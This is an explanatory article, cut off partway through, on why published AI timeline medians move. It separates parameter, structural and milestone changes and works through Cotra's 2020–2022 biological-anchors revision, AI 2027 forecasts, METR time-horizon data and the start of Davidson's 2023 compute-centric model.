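# Why published AI timeline medians move: changed numbers, changed models and changed milestones

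## What a timeline median is and three ways it can move

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, or of effect on the world. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution over dates. Readers usually remember only the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. These forecasts can affect funding decisions. Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 draft report, which became a model for later forecasts, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the funder's decision about how much to focus on AI depended mostly on whether there was a plausible case for a chance of tens of percent that the milestone would arrive within 10 to 20 years. She said that if she had found no plausible story for the next 30 years, the funder would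 have cared more about slow investments, such as work with high school students, and talked much less about AI.

Published medians move a good deal. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's medians. Kokotajlo is the lead author of AI 2027, the group's April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. His median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 from late 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026.

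Part of the movement in Kokotajlo's charted medians comes from him changing his mind, but the medians also differ in what they forecast and how they were obtained. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", while a November 2023 figure was for the date when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The two oldest medians are the project's own rough inferences from the probability he gave to an arrival by 2040.

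### From computation to a date

Many of the best-known forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone by estimating how much computation it will take. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a single model that would transform the economy if it were copied and used everywhere. She used the date when someone could afford that computation as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She acknowledged that the proxy was loose, because several specialised models might together do the job sooner, and a shortage of training data or training environments might cause delays even after the computation became affordable.

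Buying more chips is one way to get there, and better algorithms are another, because they get more out of the same chips. The *direct approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the two in the usual way. Spending on training and the price of hardware determine the physical computation available in a given year, which Epoch counts in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). Multiplying the physical FLOP used to train a model by the efficiency gains from better algorithms gives effective FLOP, or effective compute. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need only a tenth as much for the same performance. Its effective compute has risen a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

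The forecast needs one more quantity, the training requirement: the effective compute assumed necessary to train an AI that meets the milestone. Cotra reasoned from estimates of the computing power of the human brain. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates trends in what AI systems can do, and by August 2026 it was using three of them: the length of coding task that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Either way, the arithmetic at the end is short:

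years to wait = orders of magnitude remaining ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Every quantity in the calculation is uncertain, especially the amount of computation required. Cotra's estimate of that amount spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. At a steady gain of half an order of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude of uncertainty about the requirement adds two years of uncertainty about the date, which is why these distributions are so wide. Forecasters commonly draw a random value for each quantity from its assumed range, compute a date, and repeat this thousands of times. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

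A weakness of effective compute is that it depends on a chosen measure of capability, since an algorithm is more efficient if it reaches equal capability with less computation. The AI Futures Project made this point in August 2026, when its website began to show the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, by default. The project also doubted that a single number for training compute still determines how capable a model is. The waiting-time formula still works with the index because the project assumes that each order of magnitude of training compute adds a fixed number of index points. With the index at 161 and rising by a constant 15 points a year, a milestone at 191 would be two years away.

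### One wait, cut in half three times

Suppose a forecaster believes that effective compute must grow by another eight orders of magnitude and that it grows by 0.5 orders a year. The wait is 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 years. If the forecaster later publishes a wait of about eight years, the estimate could have changed in three different ways.

If new data show that effective compute is growing by 1 order of magnitude a year, the estimate becomes 8 ÷ 1 = 8 years. This is a parameter change, meaning that a quantity already in the model gets a new value while the equations and milestone stay the same.

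Or the forecaster leaves the present growth rate at 0.5 and adds research feedback, meaning that AI speeds up AI research, which brings later AI sooner. Growth now rises with progress, and after x orders gained it runs at 0.5 × e^(0.2x) orders a year. No single rate exists to divide by any more. Crossing a small stretch dx takes dx divided by the rate at that point, and the wait is the sum of all those small times:

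T = ∫ from 0 to 8 of dx / (0.5 e^(0.2x)) = 10 × (1 − e^(−1.6)) ≈ 8.0 years

This is a structural change: a mechanism or equation added, removed or replaced in the model.

The forecaster could also keep growth at 0.5, with no feedback, but switch to an easier event only four orders away. The forecast is then 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. This is a milestone change, meaning a change in the event being forecast, including a change in how a named event is defined or what it is conditional on. The forecaster would still put the old event 16 years out.

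The three medians are the same but rest on different beliefs, which the next few years would tell apart. The forecaster with the faster rate expects four of the eight orders to be completed after four years. The one who added feedback expects about 2.6, because growth in that model does not reach 1 order a year until year five. Steady growth of 1 order a year from the start would therefore support the parameter change and count against the feedback model, though both predicted the same arrival date.

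The two forecasts also respond differently to later news. If the requirement turns out to be 12 orders of magnitude away instead of eight, the faster-growth forecast slips from 8 years to 12, but the feedback forecast slips only to about 9.1. With this formula, no distance takes more than ten years, because the feedback strengthens without limit. Critics should look for this kind of ceiling in a structural change. Real models usually include something that offsets the feedback, such as research getting harder as the easy improvements run out.

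When a forecaster makes two changes at once, their separate effects don't simply add up. In the example, feedback alone shortens the wait by eight years, and so does the easier milestone alone. Together they shorten it by only 10.5 years, to 10 × (1 − e^(−0.8)) ≈ 5.5 years. The change the forecaster applies first therefore accounts for eight years, and the other for 2.5. A published breakdown such as "two years came from this and one from that" depends on the order of the steps, or on some convention for sharing out the overlap.

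A forecaster can shorten the distance to a milestone without changing the milestone, by keeping the event fixed and deciding that it takes less to reach. This is a parameter change, even though the arithmetic is the same as for a milestone change. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo did this in April 2026. He kept the event the same but lowered his estimate of the task length an AI must handle at 80% reliability to count as an automated coder, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. To check that the milestone is unchanged, one can ask whether an observer would accept the same evidence of its arrival under both forecasts.

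Parameter changes are the easiest to study, because one can change a single parameter and see how the date moves. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, did this for a deliberately small model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others from their assumed ranges. Stronger diminishing returns to software research and slower automation delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. This method covers uncertainty within one set of equations, but not how far the date would move if the equations were wrong.

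### Which number is the forecast?

Even when the model and milestone are fixed, one forecaster can truthfully give several dates. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification distinguishes four of them. The modal year is the year in which the forecaster thinks the milestone is most likely to arrive. The median arrival date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The arrival date with median parameters is the date the model gives when it is run once with every parameter set to the forecaster's median. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's view of what will actually happen, after adjusting the model's output by judgement.

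The mode tends to come earlier than the median in this field because the distributions have long tails. An arrival can be at most a few years sooner than expected, but it can be decades later. AI 2027 is the standard example. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the same podcast, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began and that this median had moved later by publication. The whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it.

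A run with median parameters can give a different result from the median of many runs. Suppose a milestone requires two steps in succession, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median of each step is 2, so the run with median parameters gives 4 years. But there are nine equally likely combinations, with totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the middle one is 10. The median is this high because five of the nine combinations include at least one 9-year step. The example is extreme, but the project warns that its own two figures can differ significantly.

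*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical supplement to AI 2027, gives several medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 2027 in a model that extrapolated task lengths and 2028 in a model that added up the gaps between a benchmark and real work. His overall median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's corresponding medians were 2027, 2027 and 2028. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 2032 from the second model and 2033 overall. A later forecast can therefore show a delay or no delay from "the AI 2027 median", depending on which of these figures is the baseline.

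### Four milestones

When Filan asked why AI 2027 forecast superhuman AI so soon, Lifland first wanted to know which milestone he meant, because the answer depends on it. Four milestones recur in the main published forecasts.

| Milestone | Who uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | Cotra; Epoch AI | AI has at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's working version: growth becomes ten times faster, so the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25 |
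| Superhuman coder (SC) | Lifland and Jurkovic, for AI 2027 | With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated coder (AC) | AI Futures Project, in its later model | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
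| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project, as its meaning of AGI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

TAI differs from the other milestones because it is defined by the AI's effects and leaves open what the AI is like. Cotra told Filan that this was deliberate, to avoid debates about whether a machine could feel or love. Because the definition was vague, she based her estimate on a "virtual human", a model that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be sufficient for transformation and somewhat more than necessary, and she lowered the requirement between 2020 and 2022. TAI and TED-AI could therefore arrive in either order. A model with gaps in its abilities might transform the economy before any AI matched the top experts at nearly everything, or expert-level AI might exist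 for some time before its effects appeared in the growth figures.

The superhuman coder (SC) can write and run experiments but need not be able to decide which ones are worth running, though Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first such system would have at least middling judgement about that too. The definition also sets numerical thresholds for speed and number of copies, so an AI that matched the best engineer on every coding task, at the engineer's speed and cost, would not qualify. The definition of the automated coder (AC) has no such thresholds, and Lifland describes SC as similar but somewhat stronger. An AC median from 2026 therefore dates a slightly easier milestone than an SC median from 2025, which makes the later forecast look earlier than it would if it dated SC.

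The gap between the coding milestones and TED-AI is larger and has changed over time. In April 2025 Lifland put SC at 2030 and added a year to get TED-AI. By January 2026 his AC median was early 2032 and his TED-AI median was January 2035, about three years later. So a reader cannot convert an old coding date into an AGI date by adding a fixed number of years. METR's 99% automation of AI research and development is another milestone, and survey questions about "human-level" AI use their own definitions.

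A milestone also includes the conditions a forecast assumes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. The AI Futures Project was less clear about its later forecasts, because its supplementary material implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some of the authors assumed there would be none. In August 2026 it specified that its dates are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Such a date should be no later than a forecast of what will actually happen, and noticeably earlier if the forecaster expects regulation or a pause.

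### Mistakes and judgement

Two sources of movement fit none of the three kinds, and one is the correction of errors. The April 2025 forecast assumed that AI would speed up research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up factor above 1, but their code interpolated the whole factor. With a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the code gave a halfway value of 3.06 when it should have been about 1.87. They found that the error had moved the model's SC median by about nine months. Fixing it left the intended equations, the estimates and the milestone unchanged, so the nine-month shift reflects no change of view about AI.

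Some changes could count as either error corrections or structural changes to the model. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's code assumed that progress today runs at the pace it would have with human researchers alone. That was an acceptable simplification while AI contributed little to research, but by the project's own estimate it was no longer true, and it made the automated coder arrive too early in the model. How this change is classified matters less than keeping it separate from new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

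The other source is the judgemental adjustment a forecaster makes to turn a model's output into an all-things-considered forecast. In January 2026 Lifland moved the model's AC date about 1.5 years later. He moved its TED-AI date about 1.5 years earlier because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy, which he thought made it too slow after full coding automation. These adjustments are as large as many of the revisions that make headlines. A forecaster can change the adjustment without changing the model, or use it to keep the final median fixed when the model's output shifts by a year. Outsiders can tell how much of a median's movement came from the model only if the forecaster publishes both the raw output and the adjusted date.

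## Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 to 2022: a lower bar, a new mechanism and new numbers

Cotra worked on her draft report mainly between May 2019, three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3. She posted it online that September, with a median of about 2050 for TAI. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and listed her reasons, roughly in order of importance. They included changes to the numbers, the model and the milestone.

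### The 2020 method

The method starts from the human brain, which Cotra's central estimate put at the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. By about age 30, a person has lived a billion seconds, which makes 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so that much computation would have cost $10 million. Nobody was close to training a virtual human for that price, so machine learning evidently needs far more computation than a person does to learn. At the other extreme, she estimated that the nervous systems of humanity's animal ancestors had computed about 10^41 FLOP over the whole of evolution.

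Most of her probability went to anchors between those extremes. Her main ones assume a model that does about as much computation per second of thought as a brain but learns the way neural networks learn. The training requirement is then roughly a product:

training computation = computation per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is one second of the model's thinking at human speed. Cotra called the middle quantity the effective horizon length. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about one subjective second, but a model that has to master a new skill before anyone can score it might need hours. At the report's median of 22 trillion data points, the requirement rises from about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a horizon of one second to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a horizon of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

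Cotra compared the requirement with the computation that a developer could afford, which she projected from three trends. In her projection, better algorithms halved the requirement roughly every 2.5 years, and the computation that a dollar buys doubled at about the same rate. Spending on the largest training run reached $1 billion by 2025 and then climbed towards a ceiling of about 1% of US GDP. On these trends, a dollar in 2050 buys about 4,000 times as much computation as in 2020, and $233 billion (1% of US GDP in 2021) buys about 10^32 FLOP. Better algorithms add another factor of 4,000, which makes this equivalent to roughly 4 × 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is more than 11 orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure and more than five below the evolution figure. This calculation is simplified, since Cotra also limited how far the trends could run.

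None of these trends responded to the others, so in the 2020 model an impressive AI system in 2030 would not attract extra investment or help anyone do research. Cotra also assumed an 80% chance that scaling up the techniques of 2020, with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, would be enough to produce transformative AI. She did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, so neither her 2020 date nor her 2022 date accounts for a possible ban or coordinated slowdown.

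The framework's result depends heavily on the parameters the user chooses. Another forecaster later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing each parameter with a value that seemed more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why anyone should call this a method if it yields 2030 and 2050 equally well, and suspected that the forecaster had started with an intuition and picked parameters to match. The forecaster answered that experimenting with the model had changed the intuition. New parameters with the same equations had moved the median by about 20 years, twice as far as Cotra's own revision.

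### Ten years earlier

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2030 | Between 5% (the model's figure for 2028) and 9% (for 2031) | About 15% |
| Probability by 2036 | About 15% | About 35% |
| Probability by 2050 | About 50% | About 60% |
| Median | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| Years in which the probability goes from 10% to 60% | About 2032 to 2064 | About 2026 to 2050 |

The revision changed the near dates much more than the far ones. Cotra's odds on TAI by 2036 roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. She expressed this as a likelihood ratio, meaning that everything she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Her median moved ten years earlier, but her probability of TAI by 2050 rose by only ten percentage points, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

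Readers found the shape of the new curve odd. It rises 3.75 points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only one point a year over the next decade, so if TAI had not arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the following ten years. Cotra replied that this slowdown made sense because developers were raising their spending quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so into the 2040s or 2050s. Another commenter agreed that growth would slow but said that so sharp a bend required being very sure it would slow around 2040. The curve also rises only five points during four years of rapid investment, from 10% by 2026 to 15% by 2030. Cotra conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028, though such intuitions were likely to change from day to day.

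Cotra had also said that her 2020 figures would have been meaningfully different on another day or under another framing. A shift of a year or two in one of her medians therefore means little, but a ten-year shift is much larger than this variation.

The two medians are also different kinds of number. The 2020 median was the result of a modelling exercise, and Cotra says it was close to her all-things-considered view at the time. The 2022 median was her personal view, and only some of the reasons she gave for it were changes to the model.

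### Automating AI research is enough

The first reason Cotra listed for revising her timeline was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, particularly scientific research. Such AI would do the work of a great many additional scientists, and technology would then advance explosively. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering. That would speed up AI progress manyfold, and better AI would soon follow and automate the rest of science.

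In her example, human researchers would need about ten more years to work out how to train a scientist AI. If they had AI developers that made the field ten times faster from the start, they would need about one year.

Cotra also thought AI development would be easier to automate than other sciences. She expected one field to need a smaller model than all fields together. There is a huge amount of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, while much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is left out of the published paper. She also saw a clear set of small changes to architectures and training methods that AI could search through by trial and error, which made training on short tasks more plausible. The lower bar therefore reduced two inputs to the 2020 formula, the size of the model and its effective horizon length.

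This is best classed as a milestone change, though the name and formal definition of TAI stayed the same. An AI that could do most of the research at an AI company but failed at most other remote work could have counted as the system Cotra was forecasting in 2022, but not in 2020. Someone who insists on the formal definition could instead say that the event is unchanged and that Cotra found a shorter route to it. On that reading, her forecast depends on a structural claim about what happens once AI can do AI research.

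One commenter disputed this claim. Automating human work speeds up AI progress manyfold only if human work is the main limit on progress, and the commenter thought that computation was often the tighter limit, even in many small experiments and especially in the largest-scale research. As evidence, the commenter pointed to the faster-than-forecast benchmark progress that Cotra had cited. Most of the surprise came from two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, where the record results combined simple, mostly familiar techniques with massive computation. The commenter argued that the available computation would still limit progress even if no human work were needed. Human labour did limit hardware development and the specialised algorithms used for very large training runs, the commenter allowed, but those fields seemed to offer less data to train on, much of it private.

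A calculation that neither of them made shows how much depends on this. If experiments waiting for computation take up half the time a research advance needs, even infinitely fast AI researchers could at most double the pace, shortening Cotra's ten years to five. If the share is 30%, the ten years could shrink to three at best. The tenfold speed-up in her illustration requires a share of a tenth or less. Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments, which would lower the share. The objection therefore removes part of the gain from the lower bar, but most of it only if experiments take up most of the time.

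Another reader doubted that a search through small changes would find more than easy improvements, and asked whether it could discover the kind of new learning algorithm the rest of science might require. Others thought the ability to automate AI development sounded like the sudden arrival of a "deep core of intelligence", which Cotra had said she did not expect. She answered that coding models already automated a few parts of the work a little, and that later ones would automate more and more complex parts. She thought this expansion could be rapid, but did not expect a long period of nothing followed by a single jump. Her answer described how automation might spread, but did not settle how much it would speed up research.

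### The rest of her reasons for an earlier date

The next item on Cotra's list is meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning. In 2020 she thought that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills efficiently, as a person does with an unfamiliar video game or a new branch of mathematics. Training for this takes a lot of compute because every data point is itself a long learning task, so she had raised her median estimate of the horizon to several subjective hours. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that such training took less compute than she had believed. She lowered her horizon estimate because the bar was now lower, and coding models that learn inefficiently and work close to their training data might still speed up AI research. A change of milestone therefore caused what looks like a parameter change.

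She then gave explicit weight to a "GPT-N" anchor, in which developers simply scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Her original short-horizon anchor covered horizons from about 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a typical value near 32, whereas a language model's horizon is about 1 subjective second. This is a parameter change, because she gave more weight to the low end of an existing range. She said she was mainly spelling out something she had thought of earlier but found less salient.

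The fourth reason concerned the model's structure. The 2020 trends for hardware, algorithms and spending were simple extrapolations, and Cotra admitted she had not given them much thought. A better model would connect the pace of research with the money and labour going into it. If AI products became lucrative, investment would grow faster than the historical trend, and AI might automate parts of AI research before anything transformative existed. In 2022 Cotra changed her beliefs about the structure but gave no replacement equations, and she adjusted the date by judgement. Tom Davidson, whose research she credited for developing this point, put such feedback into equations in 2023.

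She also considered two pieces of evidence from the intervening years. Deep learning had continued to scale without hitting a wall, but her model already gave the scaling premise an 80% chance, so this raised her confidence only modestly and amounts to a small parameter change. Some benchmarks had also moved faster than forecasters predicted, which she took as a reason for shorter timelines, though she was unsure how much shorter. Her model was based on the computing power of brains and implied almost nothing about which tasks AI could do in a given year, so she accounted for the benchmark surprise in her overall judgement.

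The last item was the cleanest parameter change, because Cotra revised only the starting point, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and left the rate of improvement alone. Her original figure was too low. A newer chip was about 2.5 times better value than the one she had used, large buyers paid about 2.5 times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about 1.5 times as much of each chip's capacity as she had assumed. These factors multiply to 9.4, which she rounded to nearly ten.

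### How many years a tenfold correction buys

Cotra did not convert the correction into years, but her growth rates make the conversion possible. Being able to afford ten times as much computation from the start is a gain of one order of magnitude.

Doubling every 2.5 years is a gain of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, so price and algorithms together gain 0.24. If spending stays at its ceiling, one order of magnitude takes about four years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of the computation used in training grew by about 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and July 2022, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. If spending is still rising at that rate, the three trends add up to 0.73 a year and one order of magnitude takes about 1.4 years. It takes less than two years at either end of Epoch's interval.

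The hardware correction could account for at most four of the ten years, and that assumes it applies to the years around 2050, when spending has levelled off. The correction shifts the median by less once other changes have moved it earlier, towards 2040, when spending may still be growing.

By the same conversion, moving a hypothesis from the typical short horizon of 32 seconds to the one-second horizon of a language model lowers the compute requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by two to six years. Moving from nearly three hours to one second lowers it by four orders, or between five and a half and almost seventeen years. These are upper limits, because Cotra shifted only part of her probability in this way. Still, the horizon is the only input to the 2020 formula that she changed enough to move the date by ten years on its own, and she changed it largely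 because she had lowered the bar.

### Reasons for a later date

Two developments had pushed her toward later dates. The 2020 report assumed that the data needed to train a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8, based largely on OpenAI's results from that year. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the data should be proportional to N. For a model a thousand times larger than a reference model, the old rule multiplies the data by about 250 and the new rule by 1,000. Training therefore takes four times as much compute, which adds one to two and a half years at the growth rates above. Cotra changed the exponent, which is a parameter change.

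Whether a discovery about training models more efficiently should lengthen a timeline depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Some commenters found it strange that it could, since developers could always keep using the old recipe. A better recipe can only reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but if it calls for more data, it raises the compute needed to train a model of a given size. The brain anchors fix the size by matching the number of parameters to the brain's capacity, which one critic called far too shaky a basis for letting good news about scaling lengthen a timeline. Another reader raised a problem that applies either way. The report's median of 22 trillion data points was about seven times an outside estimate of all the public text available for training, 3.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Audio, video and human feedback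 might fill the gap, but the 2020 trends didn't account for running out of data.

Cotra's other reason was that she had seen few commercial uses of language models that reliably added value beyond novelty. Either the models were less impressive than she had thought, or turning ability into economic impact was harder than she had thought. The equations did not include this consideration. The shortage of commercial uses did not last. In December 2024 she predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion a year later, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

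She judged both reasons to be a lot weaker than the ones for an earlier date.

### What the list cannot separate

Cotra did not estimate how many years each reason contributed, and the reasons overlap too much for anyone else to do so from the published material. The lower bar changed the size of the model, the horizon and the need for meta-learning. It also overlaps with research feedback. AI that speeds up AI research arrives before a virtual scientist and brings that milestone closer, but if the milestone is the AI researcher itself, most of the acceleration comes too late to change its date. Adding up the full effect of each reason would therefore count part of the same effect twice.

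Cotra also described pressures on her judgement unrelated to the evidence. A big revision makes people think less of the earlier forecast, so she had a reason to move too little. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, her career looked better if they were right, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early. She said she spent much more time imagining fast AI progress than slow. Neither she nor anyone else can say how much of the ten-year revision came from these pressures. The documents do suggest that a good part of it came from a change in the milestone she was forecasting, and that corrected hardware numbers explain well under half.

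### Forecasts of other events, 2025 and 2026

By early 2026 even 2040 had begun to look late to many people in the field. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credited the 2020 report with foreseeing that scaling would work, but judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and put the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The dispute over why the median came out so late is more about growth rates than about anchors. Cotra's later forecasts are mostly about other events, so they cannot simply continue the series of medians that moved from 2050 to 2040.

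In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030 of AI that multiplies the labour going into AI research by ten, as if a company's staff worked ten times as fast. Cotra replied that her 25% date was perhaps a year later and her median one or two years later, which makes them 2028 and 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given TAI about a 5% chance by 2028 and a 9% to 11% chance by 2031 or 2032. One reader concluded that she had raised her probabilities about fivefold.

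Part of the fivefold rise comes from the easier target, because tenfold research labour is a much weaker event than TAI. But the comparison also understates the rise, because the 2020 dates were for affording the training run, and the old probabilities for TAI's actual arrival should be lower still. One participant in the discussion thought his own median for TAI would be only about two years later than his median for the tenfold event. If the same held for Cotra, her median for TAI would have been around 2033 or 2034, but she did not give that date.

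The 2022 forecast is a better baseline, because by then Cotra was already picturing AI that automates most machine-learning research. The events still differ, because hers required AI progress itself to speed up manyfold, whereas Greenblatt's measure is of labour. If computation limits research, ten times the labour brings much less than ten times the progress. That difference doesn't easily explain a fall from about 2040 to about 2031, so Cotra had probably also changed her mind about the speed of AI development.

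On 14 January 2026 she published probabilities for the end of that year. She put 10% on nearly full automation of AI research and development, meaning that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. This is a higher bar than the tenfold event, since AI might multiply a company's research labour many times over while a few human contributions remained indispensable. It is still a lower bar than an economy-wide transformation, because it concerns one activity in one company. She put 5% on TED-AI, and described the main path to it as automated research in the middle of the year followed by a rapid intelligence explosion. If that path accounted for the whole 5%, she was giving about even odds that TED-AI would arrive by the end of 2026 if AI research was automated that year.

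Two months later, one of her inputs already looked too low. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that it completes at a stated success rate. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon at a 50% success rate to be 24 hours by December, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, two and a half months after the previous record holder had scored about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

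Her explanation of the miss is a small example of a parameter change. She had started from five hours and applied a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and then added a little. With the same equation and starting point, the long-run doubling time of 212 days gives about 16 hours, the doubling time since 2024 of 118 days gives 43, and the pace of 2025 alone gives 54. She thought she should have relied on the latest year instead of the previous seven.

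She acknowledged that the new measurement was weak evidence in itself. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and people had timed themselves on just five of those. She also saw a structural reason why the horizon might rise faster than any constant doubling time implies. A month-long software project, unlike a one-hour bug fix, usually splits into pieces that different people can work on at the same time. If agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, a manager AI might be able to divide a project of any length among them. She expected this to work only partly, since dividing up the work is itself hard.

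But Cotra kept her headline probability of automated AI research at 10%. Other forecasters had told her after January that this seemed a bit high, and in March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put it back "in the right ballpark". She still saw research judgement and creativity as large obstacles, and thought automation a lot more likely within three or five years than in 2026. That is not a median, but it is consistent with one around 2030. Her time-horizon forecast had changed fourfold without changing the probability that depends on it, so the time horizon was evidently not what held that probability down.

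Cotra's statements of November 2026 concern a lower threshold and a far higher one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed the lower one, which comes from Anthropic's safety policy. The company would cross it once AI progress was twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic had just said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra interpreted a new METR report on the company as showing that it already had. Doubling the pace is a much lower bar than TAI, and a lower one than the manyfold acceleration she had in mind in 2022.

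In the subtitle of the same post, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Superintelligence is a higher bar than TAI, but her statement is conditional and doesn't give a median. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Cotra as saying that the METR report "naively" points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and he takes the adverb as acknowledging that this is an oversimplification. Listing "2027" as Cotra's median would treat an extrapolation she had called naive as her forecast.

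The evidence for it is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its progress, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although many of its staff were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The commenter of 2022 would have predicted this from a shortage of computation, but a poor measure of progress could produce the same result. Mother Jones reports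 that Cotra agreed the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

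## Davidson's 2023 model: adding feedback from automated AI research

Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's 2020 method by adding the feedback from AI to AI research and investment that it lacked. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mainly estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The model's median date for reaching full automation was 2043, and Davidson put the median of Cotra's method at 2053.

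Research feedback probably accounts for most of those ten years, but Davidson also changed the growth rates and the milestone.

### A threshold for every share of tasks

Davidson kept Cotra's idea of a training requirement, and his central value for it is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He added lower thresholds, so the share of tasks that AI can perform rises as the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

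Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as automatable if organisations could profitably adopt AI for it within a year of making this a priority, and if there is enough computation to replace everyone who does the task. On this measure, AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

The next input is how much more compute AI needs to perform 100% of tasks than to perform 20%. Davidson calls this the effective FLOP gap, and his best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% threshold at 10^32 FLOP. The model's code derives the other thresholds from these two numbers by a fixed pattern. With his best guesses, AI can perform 5% of tasks at about 10^30.6 FLOP and half of them at about 10^33.7.

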